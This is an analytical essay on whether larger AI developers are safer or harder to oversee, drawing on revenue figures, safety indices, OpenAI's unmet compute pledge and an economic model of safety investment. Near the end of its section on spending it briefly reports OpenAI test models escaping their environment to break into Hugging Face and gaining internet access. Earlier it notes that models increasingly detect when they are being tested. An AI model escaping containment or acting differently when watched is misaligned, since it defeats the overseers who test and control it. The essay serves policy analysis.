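# Whether larger AI developers are safer or merely harder to oversee

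## What counts as larger, safer and harder to oversee

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They vary widely in size, and people who study the dangers of AI disagree about how a developer's size affects those dangers.

Some people expect larger developers to be safer because they can pay to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect the trained parameters from theft and employ people to respond to incidents. A start-up that is running out of money may not be able to. Others expect larger developers to be harder to oversee because they spread responsibility for a model over many units, owners and partners, so an outsider may never find out who approved a release. A government whose own offices run on the company's products also has reasons not to press it for answers.

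Larger AI developers could plausibly be both safer and harder to oversee. Safety here concerns how much care a developer takes, while oversight concerns what anyone else could do if it took too little. Much of the difficulty comes from the words "larger" and "safer", which each cover several quantities that do not rise and fall together.

### Five measures of size

Staff is the number of people a developer employs. Revenue is what its customers pay over some period. Computing power is the stock of chips it can use to train and run models, which companies report in gigawatts of electricity or in dollars. The size of the parent company is the staff, revenue or wealth of the developer's legal owner. Share of users is the fraction of all AI users who use the developer's models.

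Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has no parent company, shows how much measures of a developer's size can differ. It had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That makes it a mid-sized company by headcount. But its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). This was more than the $14.6 billion that Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reported for all of SpaceX, including rockets and satellites. Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in twelve months, so using headcount as a proxy for revenue would have greatly underestimated its growth.

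xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has belonged to SpaceX since a merger early in 2026. SpaceX's AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, but the segment is much more than a laboratory. Gerut notes that it also covers the social network X and computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. In its May 2026 prospectus SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing. At that rate the rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the segment's revenue. A good part of what looks like xAI's size is a competitor's bill.

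A rule that refers to a company's "computing power" needs to specify whether it means the compute the company owns, uses or has committed to pay for, because these are three different numbers. SpaceX put the capacity of its two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, at about one gigawatt, and its AI segment's capital spending was $16.44 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX owns the sites, and Anthropic uses part of them under agreements that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, including some $121.3 billion for Google's cloud.

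Google DeepMind's size is hard to measure separately because its parent company, Alphabet, includes it in the group's accounts. Alphabet reported revenue of $350 billion and a staff of about 183,000 in its annual report for 2024. Those figures are old and mostly describe a search, advertising and cloud business. Based on them, Alphabet has about five times Anthropic's revenue (annualized at $68 billion from its latest quarter) and about 35 times its staff.

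DeepSeek is at the other end of the scale in computing power. The Chinese company, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, according to its technical report from December 2024. Even allowing for two years of growth since, that is tiny beside a gigawatt site. But nobody knows how many people use DeepSeek's models. The company publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so many people use them without using DeepSeek's servers.

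User counts are a poor measure of size for the other developers too. SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features as of March 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated in the *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Dividing the first figure by the second would give Grok a sixth of the world's users, but the result would mean very little, because one count is monthly and the other weekly, and a person who tries a Grok feature on X once counts as much as a programmer who works with a model all day. Anthropic instead reports more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each, and any of these may provide Claude to many people who don't know they are using it.

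Of the four developers, Google DeepMind has the largest parent company and Anthropic has the largest revenue attributable to an AI business. A developer's size, when measured by its parent, can also increase suddenly. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) mentions a potential combination with the carmaker Tesla. If that went ahead, xAI would belong to a much larger company without gaining any researchers or chips.

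### One large company or a concentrated market

Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies account for most of a market, and it can stay the same while every company in the market grows. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Four rivals with a quarter of the market each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, whether each sells a million dollars' worth or a hundred billion. A single company that sells everything in a tiny market gives 100² = 10,000. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, but the index would not have changed if its rivals' revenue had grown at the same rate.

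Money for safety teams and tangled lines of responsibility are features of a company itself, but a government's dependence on that company is partly a feature of the market. A state with four giant suppliers can threaten to leave one of them, which a state with a single supplier cannot do. In AI, however, rivals also supply each other. Google and SpaceX both build models that compete with Claude, and both rent Anthropic the computers Claude runs on. The number of companies making models therefore overstates how independent they are.

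### Safety practice and safety outcomes

Safety practice is what a developer does to prevent harm, such as testing its models and responding to incidents. Safety outcomes are the harms that occur. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so a developer can avoid harm for years despite careless practice or cause harm despite careful practice.

Outsiders find practice easier to observe, partly because developers write some of it down. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel convened by the nonprofit grades nine developers, mostly on practice. One of the index's six domains, Current Harms, is meant to cover outcomes but relies heavily on benchmarks, which record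 how a model behaves on standard test questions. The institute concedes that this reliance probably understates the true harm.

Safety can be measured by the total number of harms or by the rate of harm per user. Suppose one developer has 100 million users and 100 known cases of serious harm in a year, while another has one million users and five cases. The larger developer has twenty times as many cases but a fifth of the rate per user. Someone choosing between the two products should prefer the larger developer's, while a health ministry counting total injuries would worry far more about the larger developer. Both measures are legitimate, and it is easy to switch between them in the middle of an argument.

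The number of known cases is also a poor guide to the number that occurred. If the larger developer in this example settles nine cases out of ten in confidence, it has caused 1,000, and its rate is double that of a small rival that hides nothing. If instead the small rival has no monitoring team and hears of one case in fifty, the larger developer is safer by an even wider margin than the known cases suggest. Nobody outside the companies can tell which is true. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose, and only five of the nine answered its survey. For scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

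A developer's record is even weaker evidence about its risk of causing a catastrophe. If one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance, the probability of five years without one is 95% for the first and 99.5% for the second, so five such years hardly distinguish them. Ruling out a 1% annual risk at the usual 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and no developer will keep its models and methods unchanged for that long.

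So people judge developers by their safety practices instead. That is reasonable if good practices lead to good outcomes, but this is an assumption with at least one known weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A developer could therefore run every test in its framework and still miss a dangerous capability.

### Seeing, understanding and changing

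Outside oversight means that people who do not answer to the developer can see, understand and change what it does. They may be able to do some of these things but not others.

How much outsiders can see of a developer's work depends on their access to information. The Future of Life Institute could not assess what developers spend on protecting their models' parameters from theft, because developers rarely disclose it. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release, is especially hard to see because there are no customers to complain. Growth can make a developer's work easier or harder to see. Anthropic had grown enough to seek a stock-market listing, which brings disclosure duties. Rijo found a warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2 that the company might soon reach its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.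 A large parent company, however, can obscure details of its AI business. EconoTimes noted that SpaceX's filing did not identify its AI customers' industries.

Outsiders can fail to understand how a developer works even when its documents are public. Google DeepMind publishes a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

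Changing what a developer does takes power over it, through an order, a vote, a lawsuit or a contract. Governments sometimes have this power. The institute recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release. SpaceX's ordinary shareholders mostly lack it, because Elon Musk holds 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake, that can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, and a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. It is debatable whether the trustees count as outsiders, since Anthropic created the trust.

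Open-weight models have the widest gap between how easy they are to inspect and how easy they are to control. Anyone can examine the parameters, but nobody, including the developer, can recall copies once they are in circulation.

### How both claims can be true

As an AI developer grows, its safety practices may or may not improve, and it may or may not become harder for outsiders to oversee. An imaginary laboratory illustrates each of the four combinations.

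| | Outsiders keep their ability to see, understand and change | Outsiders lose some of that ability |
|---|---|---|
| Practice improves with size | A laboratory triples its revenue and hires a large testing team. Public inspectors work in the building and can stop a release. | A laboratory hires the same testing team, and then a conglomerate buys it. The tests are better than ever, but the results go to a committee whose members no outsider can name. |
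| Practice does not improve with size | A laboratory triples its revenue and spends everything on chips. Its testing stays thin, but it has one product and one owner, and a regulator spots the problem and orders a halt. | A conglomerate buys a laboratory, dismisses the testers and builds the model into software that hospitals and ministries use daily. The regulator hears of a fault late and dares not order a shutdown. |

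In the upper right cell, the larger developer is both safer in its practice and harder to oversee. Whether the public is better off depends on the size of the two effects. Let p be the chance that a developer makes a serious mistake in a given year, and c the chance that outsiders catch and correct the mistake before it does damage. The chance of damage is p × (1 − c). If a small developer has a p of 10% and a c of 80%, its chance of damage is 2%. If a large developer has cut p to 4% but outsiders catch only 30% of its mistakes, its chance of damage is 2.8%, which is higher even though it makes fewer than half as many mistakes. To match the small developer at that catch rate, it would have to cut p to about 2.9%, or lower if each of its mistakes affects more people.

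The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a link between p and c. A developer that expects outsiders to catch its mistakes has a reason to make fewer, so p may rise when c falls.

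## The argument that size pays for safety work

The usual reason for expecting larger AI developers to be safer is that they have more money. The argument has four premises:

1. Much safety work has a high fixed cost, which stays about the same however many customers a developer has.
2. Larger developers can bear that cost more easily.
3. They do spend money on safety work.
4. The spending lowers the risk of harm.

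The argument depends on all four. Being able to afford a testing team doesn't improve safety if the developer never hires one, or if the team's tests miss important risks.

### How much of the cost is fixed

Testing for dangerous capabilities comes closest to a fixed cost. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes the same work for a thousand users as for a hundred million. But the developer has to pay again for each new model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a developer would need for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence includes a survey of possible risks, consultations with experts, test results, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. If the model improves by more than the forecast allowed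 for, the developer has to write a new safety case.

Developers rarely publish what safety work costs. Buhl and colleagues name two costs but estimate neither. One is raising risk management to the required standard, which adds no cost for a developer that already meets it. The other is the cost of documentation, which shared templates could reduce.

The cost of protecting a model's parameters from state-backed thieves is only partly fixed. A developer of any size needs secure hardware and vetted staff, but a better model is worth more effort to steal, and every extra data centre or employee with access gives thieves another way in. Prices are missing here too, as are some security commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's safety policy mentions internal compartmentalization, which limits what any one employee can reach, only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

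Basic incident response may be fairly cheap. In its survey, the institute asked developers which of five measures they had: a tested way to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a tested way to restrict what it can do, a live drill in the past year, a written plan with a round-the-clock duty roster, and a 24-hour line to government agencies. Z.ai, a Chinese developer much smaller than OpenAI, reported having all five and said its safety centre had "10+" technical staff. These are Z.ai's own answers, and a duty roster on paper may not work well in a crisis. But if the answers are roughly true, a developer doesn't need billions in revenue to have an emergency plan.

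The cost of an outside audit depends on how much there is to inspect. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, but it gave no price. Evaluators presumably have more to inspect at a company of 5,300 people than at one of 50.

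Some safety costs grow in proportion to use. In *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about a fifth to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. A pause like that costs a large developer more than a small one because more hardware sits idle or does less valuable work.

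### What larger developers can afford

Fixed costs favour large developers. Suppose a full programme of testing, security and incident response costs $50 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the programme, while a developer with $500 million would spend 10%. The smaller developer might reasonably cut the programme in half, but doing so would save the larger one only 0.05% of its revenue.

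The gap narrows when costs that grow with use are included. Suppose both developers spend half their revenue on computing and monitor a tenth of that computing, at OpenAI's overhead of 20%. Monitoring then costs each of them 1% of revenue. This brings the total to 1.1% of revenue for the large developer and 11% for the small one, so the small developer's share is ten times as large instead of a hundred times.

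Anthropic's growth shows how fast a fixed cost can shrink as a share of spending. The company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The hypothetical $50 million programme would have equalled about 12% of the 2023 bill, but only about 0.13% of annual spending at the latest rate.

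The second premise is plausible, but it may not distinguish between the developers that matter most. Buhl and colleagues expected that rules for frontier AI would cover only fairly well-resourced companies, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power, energy, capital and expertise. Any company that can pay for that training can probably also afford $50 million. The premise matters more for developers just below the frontier or about to run out of cash.

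Revenue can also overstate how much money a developer has to spare. Rijo reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Chips are often scarcer than money inside a frontier developer, and safety researchers compete for them with teams that are training the next model or serving customers. A larger developer has more chips but usually also has more planned uses for them.

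### What developers spend

The best evidence on spending would be the share of staff, research and computing that each developer gives to safety, but outsiders have only partial data.

The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving their sizes, so outsiders can't calculate what share of staff work on safety. Team names are also an unreliable guide to what a developer is doing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a dispute over whether the group that assessed catastrophic risks at OpenAI still existed. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

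Research papers are easier to count. The institute extended a collection that Zach Stein-Perlman of the project AI Lab Watch had compiled. The collection covers technical work that might plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, and leaves out capability research, papers on models' factual errors and the documents that accompany product releases.

| Safety papers | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
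|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026, to May 31 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 |

xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, a French developer, had none. Three developers therefore produced 114 of the 127 papers, or about 90%. This fits the resources argument to a point, since DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are much smaller businesses than the leading three. But a rich parent company seems to be worth little by itself. Meta and Alibaba together produced 13 papers, while Anthropic, which has no parent, produced 46. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The invented $50 million programme would be about 0.3% of the capital spending of SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI, in the third quarter of 2026.

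The counts also don't rise steadily with size. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but it published 8 papers in the first five months of 2026, a yearly pace of about 19, which is roughly the same as in 2025. This is weak evidence of a decline in effort, because Anthropic may have kept more of its research private or moved people from writing papers to testing models. The figures also don't show what share of each company's published research went to safety, because they don't include a count of all the research it published.

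Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That share can't simply be applied to the company's $10 billion quarterly bill, which also pays for serving customers. Without the same figure for 2023, or for a smaller developer, the estimate also doesn't show whether the share rises or falls with size.

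Some spending goes to outsiders. OpenAI told the institute that the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit arm, had committed an initial $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, with at least $1 billion due within a year. OpenAI didn't say how the money would be split between the two, so it is unclear how much will go to AI safety. In February 2026 OpenAI itself committed $7.5 million to an independent alignment research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute had set up.

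### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing

OpenAI's history shows that a developer can promise far more resources for safety work than it delivers. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and pledged the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and they said the team never got close to that share. The team's quarterly computing budgets were far below the pledge, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Tech Brew, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, reported that the team received around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

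The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Even if it meant 20% in each year, the team's share of OpenAI's total computing would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling every year, according to You. If its total computing had grown at the same rate, a team that received a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years would have had about 0.7% of the total (20% divided by 27) by the fourth year.

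In May 2024 both leaders of the team left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people by then, and moved its researchers into its wider research organization. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a possible case for the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority.

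OpenAI does devote some resources to safety. Two years later it accepted a 20% overhead on its riskiest work, a much more concrete commitment than the pledge. But OpenAI also had the chips in 2023, and the safety team lost the argument over who should use them. Kahn's sources thought only Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the team with Leike, had enough standing inside the company to win it.

### Who pays when safety is left to the market

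Developers might fund safety without any pledge if it is profitable. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) worked out when it would be, using a game-theoretic model of one AI provider and several competing firms that build its AI into their products. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers for it.

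The game has four stages. First, the provider chooses n, the number of data points it uses for safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model. Next, each firm chooses k, the amount of its own safety training to add. Finally, the firms compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as the total amount of safety data grows, but the provider's data is less useful to each firm than the firm's own, so Tsoy counts the provider's contribution as n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

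In the main version of the model, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider is not liable and its reputation does not suffer, but it still has some reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer AI model.

Each firm turns out to have a target level of safety data, K, and tops up the provider's contribution until it gets there:

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), with K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

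Here b reflects how costly accidents are to the firm, λ is the price of data, β is how quickly extra data reduces accidents, and A is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its costs. If the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls.

Competition pushes the firms to invest more than would maximize the industry's combined profit, since each hopes to take customers from the others by having lower accident costs. The provider may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose the provider could save ten firms $10 million each, or $100 million in total, by spending $60 million on safety. If it can bargain for half of the savings, it would get $50 million and lose $10 million. The firms would be willing to pay for the work together, but in the model each one negotiates alone, so they don't.

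In Tsoy's formula, A grows in proportion to the market, so a larger market leads to more safety investment, as the resources argument predicts, but the increase is less than proportional. If β is 1 and the market becomes four times as large, safety investment (K) only doubles. The accident rate per use then halves, but there are four times as many uses, so total accidents double.

The model assumes that there is a single provider, that firms are identical, that AI never gives one firm enough of an advantage to drive out the others, and that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk, an important omission for frontier developers. All the incentives in the model come from costs that fall on paying customers. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a pandemic that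 would hurt everyone else just as much. The developer would have to fund that work from its own profits, either out of conviction or because a law required it.

### Whether the spending lowers risk

The most serious objection to the fourth premise is that the money that pays for safety research also pays for faster progress in capabilities. A developer that doubles its computing and keeps the same split between safety and capabilities gets twice as much safety research, but it may also reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which would leave its safety researchers less time.

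*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a version of this problem in which a laboratory divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator wants to move more of it to safety. If the extra computing comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also lengthens exposure at each level of capability. In one set of runs that moved computing from customers to safety research early, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%. With a starting probability of 25%, it fell to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they can't confirm that it does. They suggest that the timing and source of the extra computing for safety matter, and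 a developer's size doesn't determine either.

It is also hard to say which spending counts as safety spending. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026) noted that Anthropic's prospectus also describes safety research as commercially valuable. To show why, the article cites two experiments in which Anthropic's researchers taught models the principles behind good behaviour before the usual training on examples. The rate of misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar situations fell from 68% to 5% in one experiment and from 54% to 7% in the other, and later alignment training needed 10 to 60 times less data.

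A method like this makes the model better behaved, cheaper to build and easier to sell. This supports the third premise, because a developer will keep paying for such work even when money is tight. But it raises a problem for the fourth, because some of what a developer reports as safety research would have happened anyway as product development, and some of it speeds up the release of more capable models. Gan found that a developer gives up little by committing computing to safety in advance, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Amodei's "synergies" may be an example of that exception. Published methods also weaken the link between safety and size, since a small developer can use a technique that a large one paid to invent.

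Defenders of the resources argument can reply that only large developers can provide some protections. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a frontier-class model that runs at its highest reasoning setting and reads each agent's full history. A small developer could rent such a model, but it would have to pay a competitor and share sensitive work with it. Some research also needs a lot of computing power. Kahn's sources said that a shortage of computing power held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas.

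This reply is right about monitoring and some kinds of research. But many of these protections guard against dangers that the developer creates by training frontier models. A company that trains only small models has much less need to watch thousands of internal agents for signs of sabotage. Scale therefore makes a frontier developer better protected than it would be with the same models and less money, but this does not show that large developers are safer than small ones.

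OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to test even the narrower claim. In July, models OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI spent part of August strengthening its research systems and expanding its monitoring. On September 20, Huxiu reported, another internal model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training its most advanced models. The August work didn't prevent the second escape, though it may have made it less serious. There was no developer with equally capable models and a smaller safety budget to compare OpenAI with over the same period.

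## What the published ratings show about size and safety practice

Published ratings allow a broader comparison than OpenAI's history does, because several groups have scored many developers on the same questions. If money matters as much as the resources argument implies, larger developers should tend to score higher.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before its release and whether the company protects whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey.

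Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, then read the evidence. The indicators fall into six domains, and each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. A company's score in a domain is the average of those grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

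Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, but the six domains count equally. Information Sharing, with ten indicators, therefore counts as much as Governance and Accountability, with four. The grades follow an absolute standard, so all nine companies could have earned an A.

| Developer | Overall score | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Information Sharing | Answered the survey |
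|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

Even Anthropic scored only a C+. The weakest domain was Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No developer scored above a D+ there. That domain also draws on the counts of safety papers described earlier, so those counts and the index are not independent evidence.

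### Comparing the scores with size

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is a simple way to check whether larger companies score higher. It replaces each company's size and score with its place in the order, and measures how closely the two orders agree. A ρ of 1 means that they are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that they have little to do with each other. If there are no ties, the formula is

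ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. For nine companies this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/120.

With only nine data points, ρ would be above 0.5 or below −0.5 roughly one time in six even if size and score were unrelated. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, ρ has to reach about 0.7 in either direction.

The nine companies don't publish comparable figures for staff or computing power, so the size ranks below are partly guesswork. The staff ranks compare parent companies, or the developer itself if it has no parent. They assume that the parents of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each employ more people than any of the other five businesses. The computing ranks assume that each of the five American developers has more computing power than any of the four Chinese and French ones.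 The order within each group is a guess.

| Developer | Rank by score | Assumed rank by parent's staff | d² | Assumed rank by computing power | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 6 | 25 | 4 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 2 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| xAI | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
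| DeepSeek | 8 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Mistral | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | | | 70 | | 36 |

When size is measured by the parent's staff, ρ is 1 − 70/120, or 0.42, well short of 0.7. The guesses hardly matter here, because reordering developers within the large-parent group or within the rest can't move ρ outside the range −0.48 to 0.48. The four developers with large parents came third, fourth, sixth and seventh, and the other five came first, second, fifth, eighth and ninth. Both groups average fifth place, so having a large parent doesn't help predict whether a developer will rank high or low.

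For computing power, ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70, which is at the threshold. But this result depends heavily on the guessed order within the groups. Moving Z.ai from ninth to seventh, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral, would raise ρ to 0.82, and other orders could put it anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95. A link between computing power and safety scores is plausible, but the data on these nine companies isn't enough to establish it.

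The two results may differ because safety work depends on what the AI developer itself can spend. Most of a conglomerate's employees have nothing to do with AI safety.

### Transparency, voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

Other ratings cover different companies and measure different things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main AI model. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the data and computing that went into the model, its properties and risks, and how people use it. The average score was 40.69.

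In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored highest with 95 out of 100, followed by two start-ups that sell AI to businesses, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Changes to the index may explain some of the drop, since 55 of its 100 indicators were new.

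Wan and colleagues also compared established technology firms with start-ups and reported averages of 46.4 and 35.6. The 46.4 matches the individual scores only if xAI is left out, although the team lists xAI as an established firm. With xAI included, the established firms average 41.0 and the start-ups 40.4, so the apparent advantage for large companies nearly disappears. Without IBM, the established firms' average drops to 30.2.

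A company's customers seem to matter more than its size. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with about 29 for the other nine. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

The team also found that smaller companies tended to be more open about how they build their models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, were less open about this but put more resources into writing policies on how people may use their models. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results at launch. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did this, but Google and Meta did not.

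Another way to assess companies is to compare what they promised with what they can show they did. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched company documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that each company had complied.

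The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Being at the frontier seems to matter more here than being large. Nvidia got 50%, and Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last with 13%. But Apple had less time to comply, since it signed at least ten months after the others.

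Wealthy companies should be able to afford to protect a model's parameters from theft, but 11 of the 16 companies, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on that commitment. They may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Some high scores are equally hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues gave full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images to companies whose models produce neither.

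The narrowest of these ratings concerns the text of safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment received a higher score than a phrase like "may consider".

| Company | Framework score |
|---|---|
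| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| Nvidia, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

Two start-ups, Magic and Cohere, are near the bottom, which fits the resources argument. But Amazon and Microsoft are only at the median, and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored higher than both. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had helped write G42's framework, so G42's score warrants some caution.

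Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 54% by adopting the best provision that any of the 12 already had on each criterion. Copying a paragraph from a competitor's public document costs almost nothing, so a lack of money can't explain why Amazon or Microsoft hasn't done it. Carrying out the provisions would cost more, and companies may be avoiding commitments that would limit them later.

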